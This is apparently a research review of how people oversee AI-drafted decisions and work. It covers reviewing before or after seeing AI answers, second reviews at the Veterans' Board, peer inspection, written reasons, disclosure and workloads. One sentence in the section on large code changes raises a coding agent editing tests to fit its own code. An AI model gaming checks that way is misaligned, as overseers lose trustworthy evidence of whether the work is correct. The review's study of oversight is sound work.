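Showing reviewers the evidence before the recommendation is less demanding than having them decide first, since they don't need to commit to anything. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 552 American adults who practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and others practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims from evidence cards without any AI answer. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and the estimated difference slightly favoured the answer-first group.

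The study tested whether people learned to check claims by themselves. It couldn't test whether they caught the AI's mistakes, because the AI's answers were always right. The two AI groups also differed in whether people committed to an answer, revised it and received feedback, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

Showing the AI's explanation last doesn't seem to help reviewers either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual pattern puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally its explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right about 34% of the time before and after reading the explanation.

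Showing the AI's view only on request still lets people ask for it immediately, and it didn't stop Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers from following wrong answers. A stricter rule would show the AI's view only when the reviewer is unsure. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposed this after a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance didn't improve performance on average. The radiologists had given the AI's output too little weight, and the combination worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. Under Rajpurkar's proposal, the AI would also read the cases it was confident about. Otherwise, a radiologist who was confident and wrong would never see that the AI disagreed.

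### What fingerprint examiners record first

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, using details in Mayfield's prints to find similar details in the blurred print from Spain. Staged disclosure is meant to prevent this by having the examiner mark and record the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, so that any later change is visible.

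In a 2015 study, Ulery and colleagues asked 170 fingerprint examiners to mark the features in a print, then compare it with a second print and update their marks. When examiners declared a match, they had added or removed features about 90% of the time. In the study's one false match, the examiner had added nearly all the matching features during the comparison.

Many of these changes may have been proper, because a clear print can help an examiner interpret a smudged one. A supervisor can use the record to see which matches rest on features that nobody saw until the suspect's print was on the screen. But every examiner in the study recorded the features first, so the study can't show whether doing so prevents false matches.

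Database rankings can influence fingerprint examiners too. A search returns a list of candidates, with the most similar print at the top. In 2012, Dror and colleagues gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their ordinary work and varied the position of the true match. Examiners made more false matches near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down, and the position of the true match affected how often they missed it. A laboratory can hide the scores and shuffle the list, which removes the misleading cue without adding to the examiner's work. An office could do the same with an AI system's ranking of job applicants.

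### Telling the drafter the result

For decades, some judges have told their clerks how a case should come out before the clerks start writing. Guidance on tribunal secretaries similarly has them work under the arbitrators' direction. Nobody appears to have compared the error rates of judges who give instructions first with those of judges who wait for a draft, so the case for the practice rests on reasoning.

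A dated instruction, like the trial judge's memorandum in *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, can prove that the judge decided before the draft was written. But it doesn't show where the judge's view came from, which may have been a clerk's memo.

An early instruction can also discourage the drafter from reporting a problem, as Richard Posner warned about clerks. AI systems can have a similar weakness. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first got a second opinion that partly repeated their own. The AI received their answers along with the case and was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any doctor's answer.

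A simple technical remedy for that problem is to have the AI write and save its own analysis before it receives the reviewer's answer. If the drafter has to follow instructions, the reviewer can ask for a separate note listing the strongest argument against the result and any fact that doesn't fit. Neither step guarantees candour, but both give the drafter a place to report a problem without spoiling the draft. The draft in *Sanders v. United States* changed Justice Brennan's mind only because his clerk had misunderstood the instructions.

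### Long texts and large code changes

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is practical for yes-or-no questions, because recording an answer takes seconds and any disagreement is obvious. But a reviewer can't sensibly write a 60-page judgment, or spend a month on a code change, just to compare it with the AI's version. Even if they did, the two would differ in hundreds of harmless ways, which would make the important differences hard to find. Often the reviewer couldn't produce the work at all, which is why they asked for the AI's help.

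Overseers can still commit to part of the answer before they see the draft. A judge could write down the outcome, the reason that decides the case and the evidence the losing side relies on most. Someone reviewing a summary could first skim the file and list five points the summary must contain, which should help them notice omissions. Before a coding agent starts work, a programmer could write the tests the new code has to pass and list the files the agent should change.

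Another option is to break the work into smaller questions. The radiologists did this with their 33 findings, and court staff who check default judgments have a list of legal requirements. A reviewer short of time could answer the two or three most important questions before seeing the AI's answers to them.

Little direct evidence supports these partial versions. In the nearest test, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks with an AI's plan and finished draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

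People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered "what if" a step changed accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically clear, but neither differed clearly from the people who had no questions to answer. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their opinion was a poor guide to what worked. The results need checking, because in an adjusted analysis looking for assumptions lowered accuracy, the reverse of the simple comparison. That analysis also reverses the difference between faulty and sound drafts, which suggests that someone may have swapped the labels for right and wrong answers.

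Approving a plan also doesn't check the finished work, and an agent can depart from a good plan or carry it out badly. Tests written in advance are better here because the programmer can run them on the result, but they cover only the failures the programmer thought of. An agent that can edit the tests could also change them to fit its code, so the programmer should keep a copy that the agent can't reach.

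## Do second reviews, written reasons, disclosure and workload limits work?

A reviewer who decides before seeing the draft is still the only person checking it for mistakes. Organisations often add a second reader, and the US Board of Veterans' Appeals did so in a way that let researchers measure the effect. The Board hears appeals from veterans whose claims, mostly for disability payments, the government has refused. Staff lawyers draft its decisions and about 90 judges sign them. A veteran who loses can appeal to an independent court, which may reverse the decision or send it back for the Board to redo.

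### Nearly 600,000 cases and no effect

For years the Board of Veterans' Appeals picked 5–10% of its draft decisions at random for a team of full-time lawyers to review before it issued them. When the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft. Because selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared them using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back.

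The researchers attribute this to the team's two conflicting jobs. It was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the "accuracy rate" that the Board reported to Congress, and every error it recorded lowered that rate. The Board reported accuracy of between 91% and 95%. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, two of the researchers report that the team marked leniently. It found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the rate at which the court found it in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had declared free of error, the court reversed or returned three-quarters of them. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the approved decisions were wrong.

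Lenient marking may not explain the whole failure. Suppose the court would find defective reasoning in 60 of 100 decisions and the team finds it in 10. If the judges fix all 10, the court should find it in only 50, and a drop of that size would probably have shown up in such a large study. Some judges may therefore have ignored the memos or made changes that didn't satisfy the court. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended that the Board monitor whether judges corrected the errors. By June 2024, the Board had begun requiring judges to say in writing whether they agreed with the feedback and were fixing the problem.

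David Ames, who once ran the review office and co-wrote the study, said the Board was wasting talented lawyers on "an essentially arbitrary number" (SIEPR, *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*). His criticism carries some weight because the programme was his own, although he had also designed a pilot for a different kind of review.

The study compared reviewed cases with unreviewed ones, so it could have missed a benefit that improved both equally. If judges knew that any draft might go to the team, they may have taken more care with all of them. The court's later decisions show little sign of such an improvement. GAO found that over three recent fiscal years, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had explained its findings inadequately.

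### Two inspectors in one kitchen

A second opinion had more effect on restaurant inspections in King County, Washington. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a trial that randomly assigned half of the county's food-safety inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two visited the same restaurants, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. At weekly meetings, the group worked through the parts of the health code that had caused the most disagreement.

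The inspectors disagreed in 60% of the joint visits, although they saw the same kitchen at the same time. Ho measured the effect of peer review using more than 28,000 inspections that people in both groups carried out independently. The peer-review group recorded 17–19% more violations, and its members became more consistent with one another. The increase came mainly from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, according to an article by Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme.

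More citations don't necessarily mean more accurate inspections, and the trial had no set of correct answers to check them against. But the change carried over to ordinary inspections, when no colleague was present, whereas the Board's review didn't improve even the decisions that the team had read.

Several differences could explain the contrast:

- The second inspector looked at the kitchen itself, while the Board's lawyers started with a finished draft.
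- Inspectors scored violations before hearing what their partner thought.
- The county used disagreements to decide what to teach everyone, while the Board's team sent a memo about one case.
- A disagreement between inspectors didn't lower a figure that the county reported to politicians.

The two studies changed all of these things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Inspectors also observe conditions directly rather than reviewing someone else's text. The nearest equivalent for AI drafts would be to have two reviewers decide the same few files each week without seeing the draft, then discuss where they differed from each other and from the AI.

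In the 1960s, federal trial judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn tried something similar, meeting weekly to discuss the sentences they planned to impose. Theodore Levin, one of the Detroit judges, reported that the meetings affected about a third of sentences. This suggests that the judges were willing to change their minds, but it doesn't show whether the new sentences were better.

### Having to give a reason

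Requiring people to explain each decision makes unthinking approval take more effort. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested such a requirement with university students who had each written a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 gave every student eight suggested revisions, four of which were deliberately flawed, for example by citing invented references or recommending irrelevant data. The main comparison covered 129 students, some of whom had to give a written reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion.

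| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

The catch rate rose from 35% to 59%, while the false override rate fell from 19% to 14%. The students had become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, rather than rejecting more of everything. But they were judging changes to their own work, which they knew better than most reviewers know the files they review.

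Many of the written justifications were superficial. Tao and colleagues point out that their experiment shows the effect of the requirement but not how it works, so part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down.

The students had to give a reason whichever way they decided. A rule like the Home Office's, which requires reasons only for rejections, could have the opposite effect. An organisation that can't require explanations for every decision could ask for them in a random sample of both approvals and rejections.

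Earlier experiments tested accountability more generally, by telling people that they would have to answer for their performance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues proposed it as a remedy in 1996, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those told they were accountable. That is encouraging, though the sample was small and the task was very different from reading a long legal draft.

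Accountability can also push people towards the answer their audience wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that anticipating a third party's preferences sometimes leads to worse decisions. A reviewer whose manager trusts the AI may find it safer to be wrong by following the AI than by overriding it. The Texas judges who signed prosecutors' findings were accountable to an appeals court, but it accepted nearly all of the copied findings.

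### When an AI writes the reasons

Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons has traditionally made them think and helped outsiders judge whether they did, but an AI system can undermine both effects.

Written reasons are weaker evidence of careful review whenever a reviewer can get a good explanation without opening the file. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of an office's reviewers are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones write specific, convincing reasons. Then 90% of the convincing reasons come from careful reviewers. If the careless ones have an AI write their reasons, and 90% of those are convincing too, only half of the convincing reasons come from careful reviewers. Since half of the reviewers were careful to begin with, a convincing reason is then no evidence that its reviewer was careful.

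Demanding more detailed reasons won't solve this, because an AI system can generate those too. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) requires a rationale to state the assumptions behind a decision and the conditions that would reverse it. The paper describes a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials and produces these rationales automatically.

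Reasons that AI may have written are still useful because another person can check them. If a reviewer writes that a claim fails because the notice arrived after 90 days, a colleague can look up the date. But the explanation doesn't show that the reviewer looked it up. To check that, the organisation would have to watch the reviewer write the reasons without AI, or ask for them in conversation.

### Telling people who drafted the decision

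A duty to disclose who or what drafted a decision would give the losing side a reason to check it closely. That could matter a great deal, since the losing side discovered most of the faulty AI-assisted rulings described earlier. Someone who knows that an AI system was involved can also ask the court to preserve the system's logs before they are lost.

Disclosure depends on the honesty and precision of the person making it. The parties in the Yukos case knew that the tribunal had an assistant, but the chairman had described the assistant's role as administrative. A statement such as "AI assisted with this decision" could cover anything from correcting punctuation to deciding the outcome. A useful notice would specify which parts the AI drafted, what the reviewer gave it and whether the reviewer had settled the outcome before using it.

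Asking for consent, as the LCIA's rules require for a tribunal secretary's tasks, gives the parties more power because they can object before a decision is made. But consent means less when refusing would hurt them. A veteran facing a wait of several years might accept an AI-drafted decision just to get an answer sooner.

*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports the effect of a different kind of disclosure in King County, where restaurants had to display ratings based on their inspections. Inspectors recorded fewer of the most serious violations, but separate inspectors, whose findings the restaurants never saw, found no appreciable change in risky food handling. The county's inspectors probably became more lenient once their findings had public consequences.

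Telling a party that an AI drafted a judgment differs from publishing a restaurant's rating, so the result may not apply there. The result is more relevant to proposals to publish reviewers' override rates or accuracy scores. The people who record errors may record fewer if each one embarrasses someone, as the Board's accuracy rate also suggests.

### Banning AI drafts or supervising them

Quebec's guidelines advise judges not to let AI draft any part of their analysis, while most guidance on tribunal secretaries allows some drafting under supervision. A ban is easier to enforce and preserves the thinking that comes with writing. Supervised drafting saves more time but works only if someone actually supervises it.

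The Veterans' Board illustrates the risk of supervised drafting. Its judges have to decide 25–30 cases a week, and a typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits. A 40-hour week leaves 80 to 96 minutes per case. Reading 2,000 pages of 300 words each would take more than 15 hours, even at 650 words a minute. The judges therefore have to rely on someone else to select the evidence, even if the rules assign the decision to them.

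If AI drafting were banned, the judges would still depend on the staff lawyers, and they would have even less time if those lawyers worked more slowly. The Board's record also doesn't show that supervised drafting causes errors, because there is no comparison group of judges who wrote their own decisions under the same quota.

Whether to ban AI drafting should depend on what the text is for. In a disputed judgment, working out the reasons is part of making the decision, so there is a good case for having the judge write at least the central reasoning. A ban is harder to justify for a standard order that records what the parties agreed, where the main risk is a wrong name or date.

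### More time and fewer cases

Reviewers can't check material they have no time to read, but given more time, they may not use it to check. Neither the puzzle experiments nor the survey of Dutch judges clearly linked time pressure to greater deference, so haste may harm reviewers' own reasoning more than their willingness to disagree.

Pressure to decide faster seems to lower quality. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite research on the "six-month list", which encourages US federal trial judges to finish cases sooner. The list speeds up decisions but probably makes them worse. At the Veterans' Board, output rose by 62% between 2017 and 2018, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288. One judge told the researchers he was signing decisions he would once have refused to sign, and said, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." The Board still reported an accuracy rate of 94%, which would have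 suggested that the extra cases had not reduced quality.

After finding that Utah's judges typically reviewed a warrant in about three minutes, de Figueiredo and colleagues suggested several reforms. States could pay for more judges or create specialist posts for reviewing warrants. They could also have a panel review the most dangerous requests, such as those for "no-knock" warrants, which let police enter a home without announcing themselves. The judge who approved the no-knock warrant for Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, where police shot her dead in 2020, reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes.

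Other proposals would change how judges use the time they have. A second judge could occasionally watch a colleague handle an hour of requests, or a group including prosecutors and defence lawyers could review past decisions. Judges could also see their own review times and learn whether the searches they approved found anything. The chatbot experiments give some support to telling judges what the searches found, because people in those experiments became much better at resisting bad advice once they learned which answers were wrong.

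De Figueiredo and colleagues draw their evidence for audits largely from research on tax, where the threat of an inspection can make people take more care. They know of no experiment showing that judges change their behaviour when they learn how their peers behave. The Veterans' Board ran random reviews for years, which is also a reason for caution. An audit needs a reviewer who is free to find errors, and the person who made them has to hear the result.

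### Designing the reviewer's job

People who used to do a task themselves may not know what overseeing it involves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience of marking students' work checked an AI system's grades. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer, found this impossible and became frustrated. They then looked for better ways to use their time, such as concentrating on unusual answers or students the AI had narrowly failed.

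Faas and colleagues drew up 12 points for designers to consider, based on these experiences and research on what makes jobs satisfying. They suggest varying the kinds of case a reviewer sees, making the purpose of the role clear, letting reviewers choose the order and method of their checks, and showing them what their corrections achieve. The participants also wanted to talk to other reviewers, which King County's inspectors had found valuable.

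These ideas are sensible, but the workshops didn't measure whether they helped anyone catch more errors. One idea is to give the screen a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, to discourage reviewers from marking everything again. This could make nominal oversight harder to detect, because an untouched grade might mean that the reviewer agreed with it or never looked at it. The system should at least record which answers the reviewer opened.

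Reviewers are free to reject drafts only if the way their work is measured allows for it. If a reviewer must clear 30 drafts a day and a rejection takes an hour, every rejection makes the target harder to reach. The organisation could count a well-founded rejection as several completed drafts, or pass the rejected draft to someone else to rewrite. It could also check whether people who reject drafts more often get worse evaluations or fewer promotions. Reviewers will notice such a pattern even if the written policy encourages them to disagree.

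### How the safeguards compare

Each verdict below applies to the settings in which researchers tested that safeguard. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from a related measure or a different kind of work.

| Safeguard | How it should help | Strongest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second review of a finished draft | Another reader finds errors before the decision goes out | Ho and colleagues: no effect on appeals or returned cases | Shown not to help, as the Board ran it |
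| Separate assessments by peers | Disagreements reveal mistakes and guide training | Ho: 17–19% more violations recorded | Shown to help food inspectors |
| Written reasons for every choice | Approving takes some thought | Tao and colleagues: acceptance of flawed suggestions fell from 65% to 41% | Shown to help students |
| Personal accountability | People expect to answer for errors | 52 students: the extra errors with a less reliable aid disappeared | Promising, but depends on the audience |
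| Answering before seeing the AI's view | The reviewer forms an independent view | Several experiments: more resistance to wrong advice in some, no clear gain in overall accuracy | Mixed |
| Disclosure and consent | The parties know to check or object | Ho and Elias: public ratings made inspectors more lenient | Indirect, and not encouraging for public scores |
| Ban on AI drafting of reasons | The reviewer has to work out the argument | Reasoning about what people learn by writing | Indirect |
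| AI drafting under supervision | The reviewer saves time but keeps the decision | The Board's record with human drafters, without a comparison group | Indirect |
| Lighter workload | The reviewer has time to check | de Figueiredo and colleagues, citing research on deadlines: faster decisions, probably of lower quality | Indirect, but likely to help |
| Random audits of reviewers | People take more care when someone may check | Research on tax inspections | Indirect |
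| Varied work and freedom to reject | Reviewers stay engaged and can afford to disagree | Faas and colleagues: workshops with 12 people | Untested in those workshops |
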